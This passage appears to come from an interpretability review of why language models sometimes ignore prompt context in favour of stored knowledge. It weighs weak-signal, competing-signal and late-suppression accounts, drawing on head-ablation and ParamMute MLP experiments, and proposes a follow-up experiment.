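The weak-signal account has the least direct support. None of these studies shows that attention's contextual contribution was smaller when a model ignored its prompt than when the model followed it. The best evidence is that enlarging the dark part of the stream made two text models follow passages more often, which suggests that some signal needed for using context can be too small.

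The evidence for a competing signal is stronger. Removing memory heads made text models follow the prompt, and so did removing selected MLPs in the *ParamMute* experiments. The heads that matter change with the prompt, so these results better support the idea that answers compete than the idea that two fixed groups of components do.

Late suppression could explain why the competing signal is strong on some prompts and weak on others. It has the most specific experimental support, but only from three vision-language models and three kinds of question. The results for names involve only text and agree with the reduced recall in Llama-2 and Phi-2. Nobody has yet shown that late suppression is why a text-only model ignores a written document.

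Both accounts can also be true. Early in the network, context may fail to suppress recall at the subject's tokens. Late heads then carry both answers to the last token, where the outcome depends on how far each answer moves the readout. Researchers could connect this with size by repeating the attention-blocking experiment and measuring both the length of the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens and their components along the stored answer's direction. That would show whether suppression shortens these outputs or mainly turns them away from the stored answer.
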